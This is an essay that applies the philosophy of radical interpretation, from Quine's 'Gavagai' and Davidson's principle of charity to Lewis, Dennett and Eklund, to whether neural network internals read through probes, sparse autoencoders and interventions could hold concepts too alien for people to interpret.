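# Can a neural network be too alien to interpret? Charity, non-human concepts and incoherence

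## Interpreting strangers and interpreting networks

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker or a system means, believes and wants, starting with no knowledge of any of these. Philosophers have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly with human strangers in mind, but the task now also applies to neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so somebody has to find out afterwards. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by studying a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Most of its researchers look for concepts that people already have. The older philosophical work bears directly on whether a network must contain such concepts, and on what anyone could make of it if it did not.

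### A linguist without a dictionary

The usual starting point is a thought experiment that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine published in 1960. A linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has learned. She has no interpreter or dictionary, and she can't rely on similar words as an English speaker can with Frisian. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess to test.

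To test her translation of "Gavagai", Quine's linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether the man assents, dissents or does neither. Listening isn't enough, because he volunteers only one sentence at a time. If the language has separate sentences for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", she would never learn by listening that he would also have agreed to "animal" when he happened to say "rabbit". To understand his answers, she needs to tell yes from no, and gestures are a poor guide across cultures. She often hears "evet" and "yok", so she tries echoing the man's own remarks back to him. If he mostly responds with "evet", she takes it to mean "yes".

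She also has to check that the rabbit is what prompts the assent. If "Gavagai" meant that somebody was away tracking a giraffe, the man might agree to it all day, whether or not he saw a rabbit. So she changes the scene and asks again to see whether his answer changes. This is how she works out the sentence's stimulus meaning, Quine's term for the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent together with those that would prompt him to dissent.

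This evidence does not settle the translation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a second translator who suspects that these people recognise only particulars and no whole objects, and so writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every assent and dissent fits his version as well as the first translator's. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it, such as its ear.

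Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, gave radical interpretation its name in 1973. Quine's linguist matches sentences with sentences, while Davidson's interpreter has the larger task of stating the conditions in the world under which each of the speaker's sentences would be true. She also has to work out the speaker's beliefs, because whether he holds a sentence true depends both on what it means and on what he believes. To work out meaning and belief together, Davidson relies on the principle of charity, the rule that an interpretation should make its subject largely rational and right.

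Quine and Davidson allow their interpreters only behaviour and surroundings. David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, imagined knowing every useful fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He did not think of this as a real-life task, since nobody has that much information about a brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the interpretation of AI systems as a further version of the project, which starts from the facts about a computation. He observes that researchers come close to having that much information about a neural network.

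### A researcher with every number

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training gradually adjusts the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, to bring the outputs closer to the ones the trainers want. The weights usually stay fixed once training stops.

Older AI programs worked on symbols that meant something to their programmers, such as "red" or "dog", so people rarely had to ask what the program was manipulating. Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, contrasts this with a modern network in which an engineer finds the value 0.42 at neuron 456 and learns nothing from it, even though the value is exact. Demichelis compares the engineer to Quine's linguist. The comparison holds up well, although the two have very different evidence to work from.

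The researcher has much richer evidence about a network than an interpreter has about a stranger. Chalmers lists the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that her observations have no measurement error, that she can repeat any experiment perfectly, and that she can change any number in the network at any time, to any precision. They compare her to a physicist who could see and move every particle at will but still did not understand the weather. A researcher with access to the training data can also look up what the network learned from, whereas Quine studied the speaker's present dispositions and set aside how he had acquired them.

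Behaviour still matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that finding an internal component explains little until researchers have shown what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system.

The linguist has the same kind of eyes as the speaker, and a running rabbit catches the attention of both. Quine argues that she can generalise from a few cases of "Gavagai" because what those cases have in common is salient to both of them. When a sentence has no such obvious trait (his example is "bachelor"), she cannot generalise from samples in this way, but she can still settle in the village and learn the language as an infant would. A researcher has no obvious way to do the same with a neural network. Language models complicate the comparison because they produce fluent English, which appears to need no translator, but their internal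 numbers have to be interpreted without a dictionary.

### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one point while processing an input. When a language model processes the word "Paris", for example, each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The 0.42 at neuron 456 would be one entry in such a list.

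Single entries are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several things that look unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input or of the ongoing computation that the network represents. Researchers also use the word for whatever inside the network represents that property, an ambiguity that Williams and colleagues trace to conflating a representation's content with its vehicle. A common working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space in which every possible activation is a point. To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds the results. In a toy network with two-number activations, if the direction for "blue" is (0.6,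 0.8) and the current activation is (3, 1), the strength of "blue" is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. To build a probe for "cat", they run many pictures through the network, label each activation by whether it came from a cat picture, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, one for each dictionary item and most of them zero. Its decoder $D$ multiplies each item by its coefficient and adds everything up, to get back something close to $h$. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise the following quantity, averaged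 over a great many activations:

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values weighted by $\lambda$. Counting the nonzero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but a count changes in jumps, and this kind of training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all its coefficients and lengthening its dictionary items to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of every item at one.

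The result is a dictionary with a great many entries and no definitions. To label an entry, a researcher or an automated pipeline collects the inputs that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. If entry 3,107 is active mainly on passages about suspension bridges, "suspension bridge" becomes its working translation. This is much like writing down "Lo, a rabbit", and it likewise works only if the observer can spot the common trait.

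An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation to see what changes downstream. In an example Chalmers describes, researchers take a network that plays the board game Othello and alter the activation that seems to encode a black piece on square e4 so that it encodes a white piece. They then look at which move the network makes. In another kind of intervention, activation patching, researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and restore the original activations in later layers a few at a time to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris".

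In Chalmers's classification, many theories of what an internal state represents appeal to information (which conditions in the world the state correlates with), use (what the state causes), or both. Probes provide evidence about the first and interventions about the second. Quine's linguist can also intervene, by producing a rabbit, but only on the speaker's external stimuli.

### Three ways to fail

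Interpretation can go wrong because there is no translation, because there are too many, or because there is nothing to translate.

A dog on a walk sniffs one lamppost for a full minute and ignores the next. It is plainly responding to some difference that its owner has no word for. This is a case of no translation, but it may be a mild one, since a chemist with the right instrument might identify the compounds involved and teach the owner a name for them. A non-human concept is likewise a distinction that a network uses and for which people have no existing concept, whether or not they could learn one. An untranslatable representation, which is a much stronger idea, would be a stable internal distinction that affects what the network does but that no human concept could capture, however much people learned. Barez and colleagues leave room for at least the milder case when they define a concept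 as a distinct, reusable unit of information which "need not admit a natural human description".

An interpreter can have too many translations, as in the rabbit and rabbit-part problem. Indeterminacy is the situation in which several incompatible interpretations fit all the evidence equally well, including evidence that nobody has collected yet. Quine held that in such a case there is no fact about which of them is correct. A line drawing of a wire cube is a simple example. It can be seen as a cube viewed from above or from below, both readings account for every line, and examining the drawing more closely will not settle which is right. An ordinary shortage of evidence is different, because more evidence can resolve it. Demichelis gives the example of an image classifier whose training photographs of wolves all showed snow, so "wolf" and "snow" fitted the training pictures equally well.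 A photograph of a wolf on grass would separate those two readings.

When a cat walks across a keyboard, the letters it types have no meaning to translate, even if a determined reader could find an abbreviation among them.

Interpreters will find these failures hard to tell apart. If a researcher studies a direction for a month and can't make sense of it, the direction may represent a distinction foreign to her, or it may be meaningless, like the cat's typing. Her notes could look the same in either case. Having too many translations is worse in one respect, because it can look like success. A researcher who stops at the first reading that fits won't notice the others.

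### Whole systems and their parts

Quine, Davidson and Lewis were all interpreting people. Beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes (states directed at a claim, such as believing that it is raining) belong to a whole speaker, not to a single neuron. Interpretability researchers mostly study smaller parts of a system, one direction or one dictionary entry at a time. Chalmers marks this difference by separating conceptual interpretability, the study of which concepts are active in a system, from propositional interpretability, the study of what the system believes and aims at.

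Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to identify its attitudes. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we know the whole claim, we still need to know the system's attitude to it, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

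A thermostat is a simple example of the two levels. Chalmers allows that it may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70, in a thin sense that requires no mind. In an old-fashioned model, a metal strip tracks the temperature by bending as it warms. The strip has no aim by itself, and the aim appears only when one considers the strip, the dial and the boiler together.

Success in interpreting a whole system therefore doesn't guarantee success in interpreting its parts, or the reverse. People interpret their friends without knowing what any of their neurons represent, and they can tell that a chess program is trying to win without understanding its internal numbers. Conversely, a network could have many directions that correspond neatly to "cat" or "bridge" but no stable set of beliefs or aims as a whole. Some of the philosophical arguments also apply at only one level. According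 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson held that if an interpreter cannot find enough logical consistency in someone's behaviour, there is nobody to interpret. This requirement applies to a speaker who reasons from one belief to another. A single direction doesn't reason, so if it has no content, the reason cannot be that kind of inconsistency.

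## The principle of charity and its versions

The principle of charity began as a rule about names. N. L. Wilson, who coined the phrase in 1959, proposed that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest possible number of the speaker's statements true. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, gives an example with five statements about "Peter". If four of them are true of one man and only two are true of another, the speaker is talking about the first man. Wilson meant this as part of an explanation of how words come to refer to things. For him, the count helps determine whom "Peter" refers to, rather than merely providing evidence of it.

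Wilson's rule selects the candidate that makes the most of a speaker's beliefs true, but it sets no minimum number. In another of Jackman's cases, a speaker has fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", seven of them true of one man and no more than six true of anybody else. The name refers to that man even though most of the speaker's beliefs about him are false. Giving a speaker as many true beliefs as possible is therefore different from making most of his beliefs true, and Jackman complains that arguments for the second don't support the first. The difference matters when a subject is so strange that even the best interpretation is a bad one.

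Simply counting true beliefs is also not enough, so Jackman weights each belief by how firmly the speaker would hold on to it if it conflicted with his other beliefs. When water drips from an air conditioner onto a pedestrian and he says "It's raining", an interpreter could make him right by taking his word "rain" to cover the drips. But he also believes that rain doesn't come from air conditioners, and if he found out where the water came from, he would keep that belief and take back his remark, so that belief gets more weight.

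Quine adopted charity as a maxim for translators in 1960: "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Labinaz, in *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, gives the example of a man who, in translation, agrees both that the rabbit is on the grass and that it isn't. The translator should suspect her translation of "and" or "not" before she decides that he accepts contradictions. A decade later Quine had a second maxim, "Save the obvious". It says that sentences nearly everyone in a community accepts without hesitation should come out true in translation, and preferably obvious. If people standing in the rain won't assent to a sentence, it probably doesn't mean "It is raining". Jackman points out that this maxim gives a translator little help with sentences that aren't obvious.

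### One piece of evidence, two unknowns

Quine treated charity mostly as good advice, but Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can interpret a stranger without it. Davidson assumes that an interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. But whether he holds it true depends on both what it means and what he believes, so she can't work out either from his attitude alone. If the speaker assents to "Gavagai" when a rabbit is there, the sentence may mean that a rabbit is there, and he believes that one is. Or it may mean that a fox is there, and he has mistaken the rabbit for a fox.

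In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis traces Davidson's solution to Frank Ramsey, who worked on a similar problem in the theory of choice. Whether a man bets on a horse depends on both how likely he thinks it is to win and how much he wants the prize, but an observer sees only the bet. The method is to hold one factor fixed and solve for the other.

Davidson's interpreter holds belief constant in order to work out meaning. She doesn't know what "Gavagai" means, but she has beliefs about the speaker's surroundings, and she assumes he shares them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the procedure in stages. She first notes that at noon on Saturday the speaker holds "Gavagai" true and a rabbit is in his view. After many such observations, she generalises that speakers of his language hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She then concludes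 that "Gavagai" *is* true when, and only when, the speaker can see a rabbit. This last step goes from what speakers accept to what is true, so it is safe only if they are mostly right about rabbits.

Davidson's charity combines two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons by the laws of logic, which helps her find his logical words. For example, if he accepts a compound sentence but rejects one of its halves, the word joining the halves is probably not "and". Under the principle of correspondence, she assumes that he believes about his surroundings what she would believe in his position. This works best for things in plain view, because a speaker can be reasonably wrong about last year's harvest in many more ways than about a rabbit in front of him.

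Davidson writes that "charity is forced on us". An interpreter who refused to assume any agreement with a speaker would have no translation at all, and so could not even tell when the speaker was mistaken. Two people can disagree about whether a rabbit is ill only if they agree on a good deal about rabbits.

### The ketch and the yawl

In Davidson's example, two friends who speak the same language see a ketch sail past, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have a tall mast with a shorter one behind it, but the shorter mast is ahead of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. So either the speaker uses "yawl" in the ordinary way and has misidentified the boat, or he has seen the boat correctly and uses "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch.

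His remark fits both readings, so the listener has to judge by the circumstances. If the speaker has good eyes and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word differently than that he has failed to see where the mast stands. In fog, a mistake about the mast would be more plausible because it is easy to make. Davidson allows for what he calls "explicable error", so his interpreter can attribute false beliefs to a speaker as long as she can explain them.

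The listener can test her guess. If a real yawl passes and her friend calls it a ketch, he has probably swapped the two words. If he calls it a yawl too, he may use that word for both kinds of boat. But suppose he then says that a yawl carries its small mast behind the rudder post. Taking "yawl" to mean ketch made his first sentence true, but it makes this one false, and it begins to look as if he misjudged the boat. So an interpreter has to apply charity to everything a speaker says taken together.

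### What one would believe in the stranger's place

A straight stick half under water looks bent. Suppose a stranger who has never handled such a stick points at it and says a sentence he otherwise uses only for things like hooks and elbows. It seems much better to conclude that he means "that is bent" and is wrong, as anyone in his position might be, than to make him right by choosing a reading such as "that is bent or half under water".

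Richard Grandy defended this kind of reading in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) and named it the principle of humanity. In Daniel Dennett's wording, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, an interpreter attributes "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". She may therefore attribute to the stranger a belief she knows is false. Davidson's view is closer to this than his talk of agreement suggests. His interpreter also attributes false beliefs when what she knows about the speaker makes them reasonable, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his occasional phrase about maximising agreement misleading.

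*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis 1974) gives the most detailed version of the principle of charity. Its six principles constrain the step from the physical facts about Karl, an imagined subject, to his beliefs, desires and meanings.

| Principle | What a good interpretation of Karl has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements |
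| Truthfulness | He wants to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expects the same of the people he talks to |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether stated in his language or in ours |

A crude form of charity would give Karl our own beliefs as far as the other principles allow. Lewis prefers one that allows for the life Karl has led. There must be some method $I$ of learning from evidence, and some system $V$ of basic values, that Karl and we have in common:

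$$I(\text{our evidence}) \approx \text{our beliefs} \qquad I(\text{Karl's evidence}) \approx \text{Karl's beliefs}$$

$$V(\text{our beliefs}) \approx \text{our desires} \qquad V(\text{Karl's beliefs}) \approx \text{Karl's desires}$$

Karl can then disagree with us about many things, as long as he forms his beliefs from his evidence in the same way that we form ours.

Lewis thought Davidson put too much weight on language. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, so she makes little use of what he does when he isn't talking. Lewis would settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour, and work out his language afterwards. If Karl takes an umbrella whenever the sky darkens, that is evidence about his beliefs even if he never mentions rain. Lewis suspected that Davidson's narrower problem, taken alone, has no definite answer even if the full problem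 does.

Lewis later decided that he had treated Karl too much as an individual. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain internal state counts as storing a particular number in register 17. In one faulty machine that state no longer does its usual job, but it still counts as storing the number because that is what it does in machines of that model generally. In the same way, Karl's states get their interpretation from whatever scheme works best for his kind. Lewis adds that if Karl were a unique being, it would be right to interpret him on his own.

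### Prediction and knowledge

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses charity to predict behaviour. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett had noted that anyone could in principle predict a chess computer's reply by tracing the effects of energy through the machine, but that doing so would be pointless. An opponent does better to ask which moves would help the computer win.

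Dennett's working rule is to assume that a system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool still rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

One worry is that the intentional stance works on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could explain why it stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because this description adds no predictive power. Everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and they could choose its beliefs and desires to fit.

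The stance does add something when applied to people. Dennett imagines a Mrs Gardner on the telephone, who says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian with a perfect knowledge of physics but no notion of belief could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and every touch of the brakes. Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to take the stance, but that its success with a given system is an objective fact.

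Timothy Williamson has since proposed that an interpreter should maximise the subject's knowledge, which differs from maximising true beliefs when a belief is true only by luck. In one of Jackman's hypothetical cases, most of what we believe about the ancient philosopher Thales happens to be true of some hermit whom no chain of memory or testimony connects to us. An interpreter who maximises true beliefs would take "Thales" to refer to the hermit. An interpreter who maximises knowledge would not, because nobody could know anything about the hermit through those beliefs. Jackman gets the same result without appealing to knowledge. We believe very firmly that memories and reports about a person have to come from that person, and this belief outweighs the ones that are true of the hermit by luck.

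### A subject unlike the interpreter

The versions of the principle give different results for an animal that navigates by echo, has no colour vision and has just stopped in front of a red wall. An interpreter who only maximises agreement credits the animal with her own belief that the wall is red. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity doesn't, because the animal has no evidence about colour.

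But the principle of humanity requires her to say what she would believe in the animal's place, and it isn't clear what that means. If she keeps her own brain, she hears a series of clicks and learns very little about the wall. If she imagines having the animal's brain too, she is just imagining the animal, and her knowledge of herself no longer helps. Lewis's version is a compromise in which she imagines having the animal's evidence but keeps her own method of learning and basic values. This assumes that the animal is like her in those two respects, which could be false, since it might generalise from its echoes in ways that no human would.

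Lewis knew that training affects both the method and the values. His examples are people who learn to beware of hasty generalisation and people who learn to like raw eel. Unless common sense tells us what these effects are, he would ignore them and avoid applying the principle too strictly. That is reasonable for Karl, but it is a much larger concession for a subject that shares neither our senses nor our upbringing, because the more an interpreter relaxes the principle, the less guidance it gives.

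Dennett's rule requires less imagination. She attributes a belief about the wall's distance, because the animal's experience makes that truth available and it matters to the animal's interests, but she doesn't attribute one about the colour. But she has to know what those interests are, and Dennett's starting list for people (survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment) would be little help with a subject that needs none of these. If she maximises knowledge, she also leaves out the colour, but she still has to decide what the animal can know from an echo. Whichever version she uses, she can state the animal's beliefs only in her own concepts. Charity is a rule for choosing among interpretations she can already formulate, so it doesn't supply a concept she lacks.

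### Whether charity has to succeed

Even if interpretation must use charity, it doesn't follow that charity must succeed. There might be networks that no charitable interpretation fits.

Davidson holds that an interpreter must use charity to have a workable theory, but he leaves open whether she will find one that is both charitable and formally adequate. If she can't, he concludes in a passage that Jackman quotes, we have no reason to think that her subject has beliefs or says anything. Lewis agrees that interpretation could fail, since his subject, Karl, "might have no beliefs, desires, or meanings at all". He thinks that almost every human being has an interpretation that more or less fits the principles, but he counts this as an empirical claim about human beings, so it doesn't establish that anything else has one.

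Charity can fail even though the interpreter can assign whatever meanings she likes. Suppose that a lamp comes on at random on some of twenty evenings. Afterwards, she can translate its light as "this is the second evening, or the fifth, or the sixth" and so on, listing every evening it came on, which makes the lamp right every time. Dennett's audience could do the same with the lectern. But her translation gives her no idea of what the lamp will do on the twenty-first evening.

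Davidson also has a safeguard against translations that match a sentence's truth value only by coincidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a theory of German on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Snow is white and grass is green, so the theory gets this sentence's truth value right. But it gets other sentences wrong, because "Schnee" also occurs in sentences that Germans utter while pointing at snow. The theory also has to hold as a law, and it would fail in a world where grass was green but snow was not white.

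Whether charity can fail therefore depends on the version. Wilson's rule nearly always selects an interpretation, even if it makes few of the speaker's statements true. Davidson requires a subject's beliefs to be *largely* true and consistent, so a subject can fail the test, but he doesn't say how much error or inconsistency is too much. Labinaz objects that Davidson rules out "great or obvious deviations from rationality" without explaining which deviations are great. Labinaz would replace charity with Paul Grice's idea that speakers cooperate towards a common goal, so listeners can look for the reasons behind even an odd remark.

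This vagueness does little harm between friends on a quay, but it leaves an interpreter unsure when to give up on a subject that makes sense only some of the time. Dennett accepts that there will be such cases. He compares people who deceive themselves to a half-melted amplifier whose wiring diagram nobody could draw, and says that there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. There is still a fact about how well the intentional stance predicts their behaviour, and an interpreter can measure that.

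When charity clearly fails, Davidson would conclude that the subject has no beliefs, but this follows only if anything with beliefs must be interpretable. Ellis argues that Davidson relies on this assumption throughout his work and defends it only by appealing to interpretation again. On the older view that Davidson rejects, beliefs are inner states that a creature could have even if no interpreter could ever work them out. Davidson himself says that nobody should make translatability a test of language by decree, and he attacks the idea of a conceptual scheme partly to support that test with an argument.

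## Whether a mind or language could be untranslatable

Davidson argues that nobody has made sense of conceptual relativism. This is the strongest form of the common idea that different cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes, or sets of concepts for sorting the world. According to conceptual relativism, even what counts as real depends on the scheme, and one person's beliefs may have no counterparts for someone with another scheme. If that is right, some minds could be impossible to interpret for anyone who doesn't share their concepts.

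The usual examples of untranslatable languages made the philosopher Donald Davidson suspicious of the idea. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought Hopi metaphysics was so foreign that nobody could calibrate Hopi with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. The historian Thomas Kuhn described how scientists thought before a scientific revolution using the vocabulary of people who came after it. In both cases, one language was enough to describe both ways of thinking.

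Davidson's argument against a wholly different scheme goes roughly like this:

1. Schemes go with languages, so two people have different schemes only if their languages don't translate into each other.
2. A language expresses a scheme, whether or not we can translate it, if it fits the evidence.
3. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true, so a scheme wholly different from ours would be largely true but untranslatable.
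4. We don't understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation into a language we know.
5. So we have no idea what a wholly different scheme would be.

### Schemes and languages

English and French speakers can share a conceptual scheme, so Davidson matches each scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another. He sees no good way to separate schemes from languages any further. If a mind had one set of categories and its language had another, we would have to ask which set took priority. He also thinks nobody can set language aside to compare schemes from a neutral position, because a person who lost language would lose the ability to think too.

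*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to argue that there could be alternative schemes even if there are no untranslatable languages, and that he equivocates when he infers that there couldn't be. For example, some people might have a basic colour word for whatever is green in the morning or blue in the afternoon. We could translate the word into English, clumsily, but it would still be natural to say that they sort the world differently from us. Davidson could fairly reply that he never meant to deny such modest differences, but then a language can be translatable even though its speakers think in ways that are quite foreign to us.

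### Truth and translation

Davidson takes the talk of evidence from his opponents, who describe a conceptual scheme as either organising the world or fitting it. He doesn't think the first description explains how a language could be untranslatable. People organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and would be baffled if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. Likewise, a language can organise nature only by sorting the things in it, and if we can pick out the same things, we can explain how its sorting differs from ours.

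The remaining option is that a conceptual scheme fits the evidence. Davidson thinks that fitting all possible evidence, past, present and future, is the same as being true, although a theory can fit the evidence collected so far and be false. A realist may object that even a theory that fits everything anyone could observe might be false. This objection has little effect on the argument, because the realist can describe a foreign scheme as largely true without mentioning evidence.

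The argument depends much more on the premise about truth. The logician Alfred Tarski's Convention T requires an adequate theory of truth for German to yield, for every German sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The words after "if and only if" translate the German. Davidson thinks Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, and it relies on translation into a language we know. So he sees little hope of explaining what it would mean for an untranslatable language to be largely true.

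Davidson's own earlier work casts doubt on his claim, in an address he gave in December 1973, that we don't understand truth independently of translation "at all". He wanted to explain meaning in terms of truth, whereas Tarski had relied on translation to explain truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson therefore rewrote Convention T in 1973 without mentioning translation. A defender can answer that the interpreter still has to write a sentence of her own after "if and only if", and that for an untranslatable language she would have nothing suitable to write. But this shows only that she couldn't state when that language's sentences are true. A speaker of the language could presumably construct the same kind of theory in it, though English sentences would have no translation there.

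Davidson seems to slide from the claim that we could never recognise an untranslatable language to the conclusion that the idea of one is empty. This invites the charge of verificationism, the doctrine that a claim makes no sense unless somebody could find out whether it is true. Some of his wording encourages the charge, as when he concludes that "we could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts.

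One very short argument holds that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is equally evidence that it isn't speech, so uninterpretable speech is impossible. Davidson believes the conclusion but rejects the argument because it merely decrees that speech must be interpretable. He wants the premise about truth to supply a better reason, but it does so only if it goes beyond what interpreters can state.

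Davidson's view of belief offers another defence. As Ellis explains it, Davidson regards beliefs as constructs of a theory that people use to make sense of behaviour, so an interpreter who knew all of a speaker's potential behaviour, and its circumstances, could know everything the speaker believes. On this view, a belief that no interpreter could discover is impossible. But this defence depends on the assumption that anything with beliefs must be interpretable, which Ellis found unsupported.

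### A chain of translators

Translations can lose a little and still be acceptable, but small losses add up. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This is easier to believe with a longer chain of languages. If each translation loses a tenth of the distinctions that survived the one before, only about 12% are left after twenty translations. We couldn't translate the last language, yet we would seem to have good reason to think it was a language, because speakers of each language in the chain could translate the next.

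Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would wonder whether we had translated his words correctly. That worry is reasonable if we have just met him, but less so if our translations of Saturnian have worked for years on every other subject, because charity then favours believing him.

We could also check the Saturnians' translations. If a Plutonian comes back from behind a hill and makes some noises, and a Saturnian tells us they mean there is a lake there, we can go and look. But each successful check teaches us some Plutonian, in this case which noises go with lakes. We can't check the part that stays untranslatable in this way, so for that part we have only the Saturnians' word. Their word may still be good evidence, and Davidson gives no reason to dismiss it in every case.

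### Minds that stay nine years old

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers people whose minds stay at the level of a nine-year-old's. They will never conceive of some things that other adults can. Nagel thinks there could likewise be beings as far above us as we are above these people, who conceive of things we never could. He therefore rejects the thesis that whatever exists must be something people like us could conceive of. He calls this thesis a form of idealism and attributes it to Davidson, among others.

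The case is awkward for Davidson because one of these people could use his argument. She might reason that, because she doesn't understand truth apart from translation into her own language, nobody knows any truths that her language can't express. She would have no way of noticing if she were wrong.

One of Edward's two replies in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) is that Nagel explains why his view is intuitive without answering the reasons that led philosophers to give it up. In particular, Nagel never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism only by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

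The other reply is that a truth may be expressible in somebody's language and still be beyond her understanding. A child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation but can't follow it and never will. Davidson denies only that other languages can express truths that ours can't. He could accept that superior beings know things no human will ever understand, as long as those things can be stated in English.

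Edward's reply may clear Davidson of idealism, but it makes his conclusion much less useful to an interpreter. If she can't understand the correct translation, she can't test it against what the speaker does or distinguish it from the other English sentences she can't follow. A language could then be translatable in principle even if no human who studied it could translate it. The chess example also doesn't cover all of Nagel's cases, because some of the children he describes lack the mathematical concepts themselves and aren't yet able to learn them.

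### Languages that people could learn but not translate

Edward distinguishes what a person can conceive now from what she could come to conceive without a better mind. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, may be unable to think about it, but she can learn. The same distinction applies to languages. Davidson can accept that there may be languages nobody can translate now, and he readily says that physicists changed their science when they redefined simultaneity. But he has to rule out a language that would remain untranslatable however much we expanded our own. This might be a language that no human could learn or, more strangely, one that humans could learn but never translate.

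In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund imagines an explorer who finds a language on a distant planet whose words belong to none of our linguistic categories. It has no names or predicates, for instance. Its speakers have successful science and get around about as well as we do. The explorer lives with them until she can speak their language. She also teaches some of them English, and they learn when to utter which sentences, but they can't believe that reality contains the objects and properties that would make those sentences true.

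Eklund sets a high bar for calling a language alien. Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* discusses a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a language has no nouns, so its speakers can't say that the moon rose and have to say something like "it mooned". That language is odd, but it doesn't qualify as alien, because familiar languages have verbs too. *Alien Structure*, Mahant's 2025 review of Eklund's 2024 book of the same name, explains that unfamiliar concepts or grammar aren't enough either. The language needs a kind of expression, or a way of combining expressions, whose type of meaning no familiar language has.

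Eklund's main reason in *Varieties of Alienness* for thinking such languages possible is that it would be something of a miracle if human languages already contained every kind of resource there could be. The argument is plausible for additions to an otherwise familiar language. A language with only simple sentences would gain a new kind of resource if its speakers added words like "not" and "possibly", and there may be further additions that nobody has thought of. Eklund admits that the argument doesn't establish that a language could be alien from the bottom up, like the explorer's.

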